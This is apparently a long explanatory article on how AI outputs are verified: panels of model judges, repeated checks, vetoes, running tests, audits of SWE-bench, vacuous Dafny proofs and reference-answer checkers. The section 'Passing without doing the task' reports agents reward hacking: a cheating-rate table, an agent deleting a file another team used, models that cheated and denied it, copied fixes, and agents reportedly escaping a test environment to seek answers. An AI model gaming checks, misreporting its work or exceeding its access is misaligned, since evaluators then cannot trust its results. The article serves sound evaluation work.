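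People appeared to be more independent, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for a panel of ten. But the method favours people, so this may not reflect greater human diversity. It counts whatever most people said as the correct answer, so they can hardly ever be mostly wrong on an item, while the models can.

### Where repetition helps

Repeating a check helps when the judge is right more often than not on an item but its verdict varies between runs. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare a successful and a failed attempt at the same task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The judge scored the successful attempt higher in 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation and in 77.5% with the average of 16, so the 15 extra runs removed about a ninth of the errors. Kwok and colleagues found that each further run helped less, because the errors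 on harder examples are correlated.

Repetition helps partly by breaking ties. A judge that reported a single whole-number score gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of pairs, which fell to 5.5% over 16 runs. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. A single run of this method removed the ties and matched 16 runs of the ordinary judge.

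For example, in a task to speed up a slow database query, the successful attempt checked its new query against the original database and the failed one didn't. Over 100 runs on a five-point scale, the ordinary judge scored the successful attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. The weighted average on a 20-point scale was higher for the successful attempt 77 times and for the failed one 23 times. Both judges favored the successful attempt more often than the failed one, so combining their runs would give the correct verdict.

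Kwok and colleagues then used the method to choose among five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. The success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%; always choosing the best attempt would have given 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it rose from 76.1% to 78.2%, out of a possible 84.4%. The method combines eight repetitions with finer scores and separate scoring criteria, so repetition accounts for only part of these gains.

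Repeated checks can also succeed where a vote among the answers fails. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer each problem 200 times and then check each answer up to 50 times. On one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 124 of the 200 answers were 1 and only one was 601, the correct answer. A vote would have chosen 1, but the correct answer passed 98% of its checks and 1 passed only 36%. Two other wrong answers passed 76% and 52% of their checks. A majority verdict on each answer would have accepted both along with the correct answer, but the average score ranks the correct answer above them.

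This method got 8 of 15 AIME problems right, while choosing the most common answer got 4. On a set of 140 reasoning problems, it got 97 right, compared with 75. This method also did more than repeat a question. In each check, the model first rewrote the answer as a formal proof, and when the top answers had similar scores, it compared them directly. Without those direct comparisons, the method got 457 of 500 problems right on the MATH benchmark, compared with 460 for the most common answer. Zhao and colleagues ran each full comparison of the methods only once because of the cost, so small differences may be due to chance.

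Disagreement between runs is also a useful sign that a verdict may be wrong. *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques* (Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that decide whether an alert from a bug-finding tool is a real bug or a false alarm. Klieber and colleagues ran the judge several times and checked whether the verdicts matched. They used this check alone on two of three test suites, and on the third they also had the model weigh the reasoning from each run. The three mid-tier models they tested dismissed at most 2% of real bugs and failed to dismiss at most 5.2% of false alarms. One model could often identify the original test cases in one suite, which suggests it had memorised them, so Klieber and colleagues base their general claims mainly on the third suite, which they labelled themselves and did not publish.

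A consistency check can catch only errors that vary from run to run. If a judge accepts a particular wrong output 60% of the time, three independent runs will disagree 72% of the time. If it accepts the output 98% of the time, they will disagree only 6% of the time, and the check will usually treat the wrong verdict as a confident one.

### Vetoes and other voting rules

A panel can reject an output when a set number of judges object, even if they are a minority. Compared with majority voting, this reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The table gives the results for nine independent judges, each with the running example's rates of 30% false acceptances and 10% false rejections.

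| Objections needed to reject | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 (majority) | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| 1 of 9 (acceptance must be unanimous) | 0.002% | 61% |

If the nine judges always made the same mistakes, every row would show 30% and 10%.

*Odds Law* shows that if judges err independently given whether the output is correct, each acceptance multiplies the odds that it is correct by $(1-r)/a$, which is 3 in the example. A base rate of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and unanimous acceptance by three judges raises them to 63 to 1. If the ratio is 1, no number of acceptances changes the odds. Real panels can fall far short of this calculation, as the 9.1% error rate on Kohli's unanimous items shows.

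A strict rule, which rejects an answer if any of several checks finds a flaw, suits tasks in which errors are hard to spot but convincing once found. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on proofs from mathematics competitions in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Majority voting made almost no difference because most runs overlooked the flaw, while the strict rule improved steadily with more checks. Their best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. With GPT-5-mini, it cut the false acceptance rate from about 32% to 16% and raised the false rejection rate from 8% to 14%. J rose from about 60 to 70 points, so the method did more than make the judge stricter, though some of the gain may come from reading smaller pieces.

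One objection is enough to reject a proof, so a judge that raises unfounded objections will reject correct proofs. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that the method had rejected although the benchmark labelled them correct. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5-mini, 10 identified a critical error that the human graders had missed, and only 4 were unfounded. Of 20 by the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were unfounded.

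Jain and colleagues propose a milder rule, the minority veto, for judges that accept too readily. Most of the 14 judges they tested on feedback for student programs did so. Majority voting caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because it compounds errors when judges are wrong more often than right, the reverse of the jury theorem's usual result. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, while wrongly rejecting 4.5% of valid feedback. They chose the threshold of four using labelled data, so another task would need its own.

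Even this rule accepts 69% of invalid feedback. Stricter rules can catch more, but all 14 judges missed the same 26% or so of the invalid items, so no voting rule could have caught those. Letting any single judge veto might catch most of the rest, but the judges unanimously passed only about 58% of the valid feedback, so a veto could also reject up to 42% of it.

A panel also needs a rule for how to count missing verdicts. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing or in the wrong format. The majority rule required eight votes for "valid", so each missing vote counted against the feedback. Missing votes hardly affected the minority veto, which counted only actual objections.

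### Correcting the total

Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The minority veto did this surprisingly well. Its largest error across six models was 2.8 percentage points, while the majority vote's was 14.8, or 4.8 after the malformed verdicts were repaired. The veto's estimates were close because its mistakes largely cancel. With about 7.5% of feedback invalid, it wrongly accepts about 5% of all feedback and wrongly rejects about 4%.

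Their regression method corrects the total more directly. It applies the pass-rate formula from the previous section to each pairing of 14 models that wrote feedback with 14 judges. It then uses the 196 observed pass rates to estimate 42 unknowns: a base rate for each writer and two error rates for each judge. Human labels for some of the writers constrain the estimates. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because lenient judges and good feedback produce similar pass rates. With labels for one writer, the method matched the minority veto, and with labels for five, the largest error fell to 1.2 points.

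The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer, which may not hold if a new model makes subtler mistakes than the old ones. Labeling also took about 200 hours of work for five of the models. The method produces only a corrected total, which can help someone choose between models but doesn't identify which piece of feedback a teacher should withhold from a student.

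## Checking by running the output

Running the output can catch a mistake that every judge on a panel makes, which voting can't, because a program's behavior doesn't depend on the judges' verdicts. This is how a single test could prove ten AI reviewers wrong about OpenSSL. But the result is only as reliable as the test, which can pass wrong outputs or fail correct ones.

A test shows how an output behaves on the inputs someone tried. If a sorting function sorts 50 lists correctly, that is only indirect evidence that it can sort an empty list or one with a million entries. A failure is more conclusive than a pass, because one wrongly sorted list shows that the function is faulty, as long as the test is right.

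A machine-checked proof covers every permitted input. The author states the requirement in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that the code meets it. But the proof covers only the requirement as stated. If the stated requirement is only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Some requirements have no consequence that a program could observe, such as that an explanation should be clear. Execution can't settle those.

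### From a claim to a test

To test a claim, someone has to turn it into something observable. "This change fixes the bug" could become "the input that used to crash the program no longer does, and everything that worked before still works". SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, uses two sets of tests for this. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), one set fails on the original code and passes after a correct fix, while the other passes both before and after. The model sees only the bug report and the code, and its patch (the change it proposes) has to pass every test.

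The tests should come from the requirement, because someone who writes them from the output tends to copy its mistakes into the expected results. A similar problem arises when one model writes both the output and the tests. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, found that models' solutions to programming contest problems did much better on model-written tests than on the contests' official ones.

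Before anyone relies on a test, it should fail on an output known to be wrong and pass on one known to be right. SWE-bench has one of each, the original code and the human fix. This check is weak because a test can satisfy it by checking for an incidental detail of the human fix. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies a stricter check by scoring test suites on whether they separate several correct patches from several incorrect ones for the same issue.

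The output should then run in isolation, where it can't damage anything or look up the answer. In its *SWE-bench Verified* runs, the research group Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes all project history after the date of the bug report, since that history contains the human fix.

Finally, someone or something has to read the log, because a pass or fail alone doesn't show the reason. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods. Of the 14,320 resulting tests, 19.7% failed to run successfully. Some didn't compile, some crashed, and 15.6% of the failures came from tests that expected the wrong result. A verifier that counts such failures as rejections rejects code because of faults in the tests. A pass can also be uninformative if the program skipped the check, so the log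 should show which tests ran and what they returned. If a judge reads the log, the recorded result should still decide the verdict, since judges with tools sometimes go against their own evidence.

### Wrong outputs that pass

Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems, and submitted them to LeetCode, a practice site with its own private tests. There, 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard problems failed.

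These figures are shares of accepted solutions that were wrong, not false acceptance rates, so the gap between them may partly reflect that models write more wrong solutions to hard problems. Still, two in five of the solutions to hard problems that passed LiveCodeBench were wrong.

Adding tests of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Ma and colleagues define a suite's detection rate as the chance that at least one of its tests exposes a given wrong solution. If each test exposes the fault with average probability $p$ and the tests were independent, *n* tests would detect it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. But tests drawn in the same way tend to miss the same faults. Ma and colleagues therefore replace *n* with the effective number of tests, using the same formula that gives a panel's effective votes. With a correlation of $\rho$ between tests, the detection rate approaches

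$$1-(1-p)^{1/\rho}$$

as the number of tests grows. For example, suppose that each test has a 10% chance of exposing a fault. With independent tests, 44 would find it 99% of the time. With a correlation of only 0.05, even an unlimited number would find it about 88% of the time. The formula is an approximation, but detection rates in the experiments did level off below 100% as Ma and colleagues added random tests.

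The faults that tests miss often involve unusual inputs and error handling. In the tests that ran, Shi and colleagues found a null value (a missing input) in only 34.8% of the cases where one was relevant, a negative number in 23.8% and an empty input in 38.8%, but the tests covered true and false values more than 93% of the time. They rarely checked how a function recovers from an error. A reviewer of a model-written test suite could start with these gaps.

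Past mistakes are another good source of tests. Ma and colleagues gave a model both correct human solutions and failed human submissions, and had it write tests aimed at the differences. The resulting suites caught 90.6% of wrong solutions. Each problem had about 37 known wrong solutions on average, and the suites caught all of them on only 32.6% of problems. So test suites can have a low false acceptance rate overall and still accept at least one wrong solution on most problems, which matters a great deal if a model can keep trying until something passes.

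Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, studied this kind of repeated attempt, using the short test suites of HumanEval, a set of basic programming problems, as the verifier and the longer suites of HumanEval+ as the truth. Programs that passed the short suite were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. Some weak models therefore couldn't match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. This difference between models also means that a test suite's error rates on one model's programs may not hold for another's.

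Stroebl and colleagues also found that allowing more attempts can make results worse. A model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard problems, where a pass is more likely to be false. If the harm from a wrong program is four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit for the four models they examined is five attempts or fewer, even when computing is free.

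### How wrong translations passed

The logs of a code translation project show more concretely how wrong programs pass. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) had three models translate scientific programs between the parallel computing frameworks CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL. Two automated systems compiled and ran each translation and repaired it if it failed. A translation passed if it finished without an error code and didn't print a failure message.

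A judge then examined the source programs and the outputs of 999 translations. It found that 117 had wrongly passed.

| How the wrong translation passed | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder code | 31 | The program only filled its output with zeros |
| Numerical error | 28 | Image values were off by as much as 255 |
| Skipped check | 25 | The program printed "PASS" without the original comparison with a reference |
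| Wrong parameter | 12 | The code fixed a value at 0.3 when the test called for 0.001 |
| Index, buffer or memory error | 9 | The code ignored one dimension of the data |
| Random-number error | 4 | The code used one seed per thread instead of one per element |
| Main computation didn't run | 2 | The reported running time was not a number |
| Other | 6 | |

The 117 translations are 11.7% of the total, but about 17% of the 700 that the check accepted. If the judge was right about every program, the check accepted 28% of the wrong ones, which is close to the judge's rate in the running example. The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had also produced about a third of the translations, so its mistakes could have raised or lowered these figures.

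The acceptance rule was weak because it checked only whether the program had reported a problem, so a program that did nothing would pass. Directly comparing the translated program's output with the original's on the same input would have caught many of these errors. Such a comparison has to allow for small rounding differences, because parallel programs can add the same numbers in a different order.

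### Correct outputs that fail

Model-written tests can also be far too strict. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models judge programs with how well they write tests for them, using two sets of short programming problems. The study counted programs as correct if they passed a much more thorough test suite. The models judged individual programs fairly well, but the test suites they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs.

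The models' tests imposed requirements that weren't in the problem, and many expected the wrong result. When Chen, Chen and colleagues corrected the expected results, the tests still caught 94% of wrong programs. So the models had chosen good inputs but miscalculated the correct outputs. A language model has to work out those outputs without running any code, but a computer can produce them by running a correct program.

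One remedy was to discard any test suite that rejected a known-correct program. This cut the false rejection rate on other programs from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the suites remained. Some of these were useless because they passed the check only by accepting every program. For the weakest model, 43% of the remaining suites did this, so a suite also needs to reject a program known to be wrong.

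A better remedy was to keep the inputs and replace each wrong expected result with the output of a known-correct program. This produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable test suites, and the weakest model's usable suites no longer included any empty ones. The false rejection rate stayed at 6% or less.

Both remedies need a correct program to start from. One is usually available for a benchmark or training set, but often not when a system is writing something new. The tests can also depend on the correct program's incidental choices. If a task has several valid answers, such as two equally short routes, a test built from a program that chooses one route will reject a program that chooses the other. In one comparison, the false rejection rate after the first remedy rose from 1.0% to 6.4% when the programs came from outside the Qwen family, to which most of the models tested belonged.

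The very low acceptance rates come from models that wrote each test suite in one attempt, without reasoning first. Reasoning helped Claude Opus, narrowing the gap between its judging and its test-writing from 27 to 10 points on the accuracy measure, but it didn't help GPT-5.1 write test suites. So we can't assume that a current reasoning model has the same 58% to 81% false rejection rate, or that it has none.

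*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem using human reviewers. Of 100 solutions that had failed model-written tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. Across 300 solutions, the model-written tests and the expert tests agreed barely more often than chance (kappa of 0.07). The experts judged only 21% of the model-written tests to be both correct and complete.

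### What the SWE-bench audits found

Programmers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to confirm their own bug fixes. The benchmark uses those tests to grade fixes by other people and by models, which may look quite different and still be correct.

OpenAI had tried to remove the unfair tests in 2024, when experts reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it reported on 138 of those 500 that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one set of tests for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the bug report. For example, the original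 fix to one function in sympy, a mathematics library, dealt with three issues, but the task described only one.

OpenAI chose tasks on which a model had struggled, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But those 82 tasks alone are 16% of the benchmark's 500, even though experts had reviewed the benchmark to exclude such tasks.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI investigators with a human reviewer found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers working separately found 249 (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 in the same depth, so the true number could be higher. The faults again included overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions, along with misleading prompts and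 tests that accept unfinished work. The two reviews differed most on tests that accept unfinished work, which the AI investigators judged the main fault in 4.1% of tasks and the engineers in 9.4%.

By then the best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If about 30% of tasks are broken, those models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of this, but memorisation may explain more, because a model trained on the original fix can reproduce details that the tests require and the task description omits. In the February audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled the release in which the developers had added the required parameter. An overly strict test can therefore reject a capable model and accept one that has memorised the answer.

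Other audits looked for wrong patches that pass the tests. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites one finding that 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accept at least one incorrect patch, and another that 29.6% of accepted patches behave differently from the human fix. Different behaviour isn't necessarily an error, so the second figure is at best an upper limit on the share of accepted patches that are wrong. *RoboBugBench* grades repairs to robot software by running them in a physics simulation. It ran the same kind of probe on its own tests and found more false acceptances than in SWE-bench, so realistic execution doesn't remove the problem.

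Strengthening the tests can also introduce errors. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews a project called SWE-ABS, which added tests to SWE-bench Verified and then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%. But the added tests were faulty on 53 of the 500 tasks, and the project had to revise or remove them. The 20% depends on whether the new tests are right, so it may not be the share of patches that were wrong.

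The data company Datacurve reports both kinds of error for SWE-Bench Pro and its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, a judge assessed patches by ten model configurations on 30 tasks from each benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests. Datacurve has an interest in the comparison, and it relied on a language model to decide which patches were correct. Still, it is plausible that DeepSWE has lower error rates because, as Epoch AI notes, its developers wrote the tests by hand to check observable behaviour instead of a specific implementation.

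### Proofs that prove too little

A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but the statement it proves can be too weak to show that a program is correct. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show this in *Verified but Vacuous*, a study of programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. A Dafny programmer can attach a postcondition, a statement of what must be true when the program finishes. Without one, the checker still proves some things, such as that the program finishes, but nothing about whether it returns the right answer.

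Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 programs for HumanEval with a published method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately stated specification. When they ran the programs, 1,519 passed the basic tests and 1,270 passed the longer HumanEval+ suites. At least 355 of the programs Dafny accepted therefore failed HumanEval+.

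The method's example prompt, rather than the model, is responsible for the missing postconditions. The prompt contains none and includes tests that Dafny assumes will pass during the proof. It is a mistake to report the 99.1% as if it measured correctness. The 1.9% figure excludes useful postconditions written directly into a program, so the 94.7% is firmer evidence.

Requiring a link to a specification helps only if the specification is strong enough. In one of Vempaty and colleagues' examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification, `MaxCorrect`, requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, so its proof is valid even though it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

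They measured how often something like this happens in their own system, which requires a proof linked to a specification for every part of a program. Of the fully verified programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or from the translation of the programs into Rust, so weak specifications may not explain all of them.

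One can test a specification like any other verifier. A check called Post2Exe turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on correct and wrong outputs. The program should accept the correct outputs and reject the wrong ones. `MaxCorrect` would fail, because it accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7. Of 1,316 programs that had valid proofs and passed the hidden tests, only 41% passed a set of four checks that includes Post2Exe.

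### A case where judges matched tests

One experiment seems to show that reading code can replace running it. Gureja and colleagues repeatedly trained a small model on 70,000 solutions plus a fixed set of other data, varying only how they chose the solutions. Filtering with simple model-written tests gave the weakest result. More elaborate tests, written to cover unusual inputs and neglected parts of the code, raised the trained model's score by 3 percentage points. Filtering with a judge, either GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did about as well as the elaborate tests without running any code.

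This is good evidence that a judge can be a practical filter for training data. It doesn't show that the judge made fewer errors, because Gureja and colleagues measured the model trained on the data, not the filter's verdicts. Training can tolerate a fair number of wrong examples. Requiring solutions to pass 60% to 80% of the tests worked better than requiring all of them, and raising the number of required tests above two made the trained model worse. Stricter filters removed more of the hard problems, and the model learned more from hard problems than from easy ones.

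The judges were also compared with tests that rejected many correct solutions, and such tests are easier to match than good ones. Correctness still mattered, since a model trained on solutions that passed the tests scored 3 points higher than one trained on failed solutions to the same problems. The judges and the elaborate tests had only about a third of their chosen solutions in common, so the two methods probably have different strengths.

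### Passing without doing the task

Wrong outputs can pass a test by accident. An AI agent can also pass in a way the test's author didn't intend, such as by changing the test, finding the answer or following the instruction literally without achieving its purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures agents' cheating rate: the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) describes one scenario in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A test that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

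| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating, so the rates don't predict how often an agent will cheat in ordinary work. With only 25 scenarios, a gap of a few points between two models means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to dismiss. A test suite that is adequate for one model's work could be inadequate for another's.

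A low cheating rate in one set of scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July report from the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked. Asking the agent whether it cheated is therefore a poor substitute for reading the log.

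Isolation prevents the simplest kind of cheating, looking up the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. But isolation can fail. InternetUA also reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

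Someone therefore has to search the logs for cheating even when the environment seems secure. CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI systems, advises evaluators to do this routinely. Searching one log at a time may not be enough, because some patterns are visible only across runs. DebugML describes a tool called Meerkat, which searches many logs together and found widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

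Developers can protect a check by keeping the tests where the agent can't read or edit them, and by testing for damage as well as success. The scenario with the build files needed two tests, one for free space and one for whether the files in use were still there.

### Small checking programs for other kinds of output

Many outputs that aren't programs have properties that a program can check. A travel plan shouldn't put one person in two cities at once, and a summary with a 100-word limit shouldn't have 150 words. A short script can detect either error and will give the same result every time. The difficulty is finding a set of checks that together establish that an output is correct.

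*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) automates the search for checks. The method starts with labeled outputs. A language model writes several sets of small Python functions, each function checking one property. The method compares each set's verdicts with the labels, picks a promising set, and shows the model examples of that set's false acceptances and false rejections. The model diagnoses the faults and then adds, removes or rewrites checks. After 20 rounds the method returns the set with the best score, which never contained more than six functions. During the search, the method gives a bonus to sets that are right on more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the wrong ones, which works against sets that accept or reject everything.

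The table shows results when GPT-5.4 wrote the checks. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with either kind of error. GPT-4.1 produced the outputs in the first two columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered the same questions for the third.

| Task | First attempt | After the search | On the other model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| Programming problems | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
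| Calls to outside software | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| Following instructions | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |

The first column shows why checks should not be used straight from a model. Labelled examples improved them greatly, as known-correct programs did for test suites. The second column is probably too favourable, because the method chose and scored the checks on the same labelled outputs. The third column is a fairer guide. The checks for maths and programming lost little, while those for calls to outside software did no better on the new model's outputs than the first attempt had.

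Results also depended heavily on which model wrote the checks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the score for following instructions reached 81.5 and was still 79.5 on the other model's outputs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the search didn't improve the checks for programming problems. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also gave a model the finished checks as tools to use while answering, which raised its accuracy by up to 17 percentage points.

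## Checking against a reference answer

A verifier can't execute an exam answer or a summary, but if a reference answer is available, it can compare the output with that instead of solving the problem itself. This matters most on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without references, rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of a problem set and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

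A rule can check whether the output matches the reference answer, which is how software marks multiple-choice tests. If the output is worded differently, a judge can decide whether it means the same thing as the reference. For open-ended work, such as a summary, a judge can treat the reference as an example of a good output. Without a reference, the judge can write its own answer first and compare the output with that.

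### Two correct answers in different notation

The simplest rule accepts an output only if it matches the reference character for character. A physics problem in *VerifyBench* (2025) shows why this is too strict. A particle starts at rest at x = 10 and accelerates at 6 units in the x direction and 4 in the y direction. After time *t* its position is x = 3t² + 10 and y = 2t², and the question asks for the equation of its path. The reference and the model's answer are

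$$y = \tfrac{2}{3}x - \tfrac{20}{3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x = \tfrac{3}{2}y + 10.$$

These describe the same line, but an exact match fails. A better rule might use algebra software to subtract one right-hand side from the other and check that the result is zero. That fails too, because one side contains x and the other contains y. A rule that works first moves everything in each equation to one side:

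$$y - \tfrac{2}{3}x + \tfrac{20}{3} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x - \tfrac{3}{2}y - 10 = 0.$$

Multiplying the first equation by −3/2 gives the second, so the two are equivalent. But a programmer has to anticipate this case and every other way of writing a correct answer.

Rule-based checkers therefore err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In the maths results Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and the checker had usually rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Repairing such errors in training raised one model's score from 51.8 to 54.5.

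A checker's verdicts depend heavily on its configuration. One audit tested four configurations of widely used maths checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient 95.2%. But lenient checkers can also accept wrong answers. The same audit found a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, as a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would. An error that small is harmless in a measured length, but it makes the answer wrong when the question asks how many ways some objects can be arranged.

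### Judges that compare two answers

A judge can recognise equivalent answers that nobody wrote a rule for. Two unrelated benchmarks, both called VerifyBench, measure how well this works.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers general, logical and mathematical reasoning. It has 1,000 questions with reference answers, each paired with one correct and one wrong response. Human annotators checked the responses. Math-verify, a rule-based tool, was right 67% of the time, while the best judge, gpt-oss-120b, was right 96% of the time. The tool did reasonably well on numbers (86%) but little better than guessing on multiple-choice answers (55%) and text (52%). Math-verify was designed for maths, so these results don't show that rules are bad at checking multiple-choice answers in general.

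Without reference answers, Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a judge fell from 96% to 79%, and most of the other judges lost 5 to 19 points. Even with a reference, judges sometimes rejected correct answers because the values were listed in a different order or the solver had not simplified an expression.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five models had split three to two. The best accuracy on this set was 87.9%. But 71% of the responses were wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 71%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, and several other judges scored below 60%. The set puts the five models used to choose the items, including Qwen3-32B, at a disadvantage, because at least two of them were wrong on every item.

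The other *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which includes the physics problem above, contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, all answered by one model. The study compared general models with specialised verifiers, which are small models trained only to compare answers with references, and varied how much text the verifier could write before its verdict. The table shows some results for verifiers that read the whole response. The false acceptance rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and the share of responses that were correct (45%).

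| Verifier | Maximum length of its reply | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B (specialised) | 8 tokens | 6% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 8 tokens | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 4,000 tokens | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 4,000 tokens | 11% | 6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers are stricter and more accurate, while general models accept more varied answers but also more wrong ones. The results with short replies fit that description, but with longer replies Qwen2.5-7B became much stricter and slightly worse overall, with J falling from about 69 to 64 points. Qwen3-14B was slightly more accurate than the best specialised verifier, at 91.1% against 90.9%. A verifier's strictness therefore depends on its settings and the subject as well as its training. For example, xVerify-8B rejected 44% of correct maths answers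 but only about 4% of correct chemistry answers.

Gupta and Joshi find that model-based verifiers generally lean towards accepting, though one maths model accepted only 2% of wrong responses and rejected 39% of correct ones. Some judges accept text with no content, such as a single colon.

### What a judge needs to see

A reference may not contain everything needed to check a long output. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, investigated this by keeping the judge and its instructions the same and changing only the material they gave it.

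In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system being checked had found a passage that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but it replied that its passages didn't give a cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. It caught the error once it could also see the passages.

A better judge didn't make up for the missing evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged 1,100 claims, with and without the document meant to support them. Kumar and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but even the worst judge with the document scored far higher than the best judge without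 it. Three judges are too few to rule out that a much stronger one would know more of the facts without the document.

Many evaluation systems already have reference answers, so they could give the judge one instead of the source, or along with it. Kumar and colleagues tried both on news summaries, using a correct human-written summary as the reference. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to find the wrong sentences, which made up about half of the 632 it was given.

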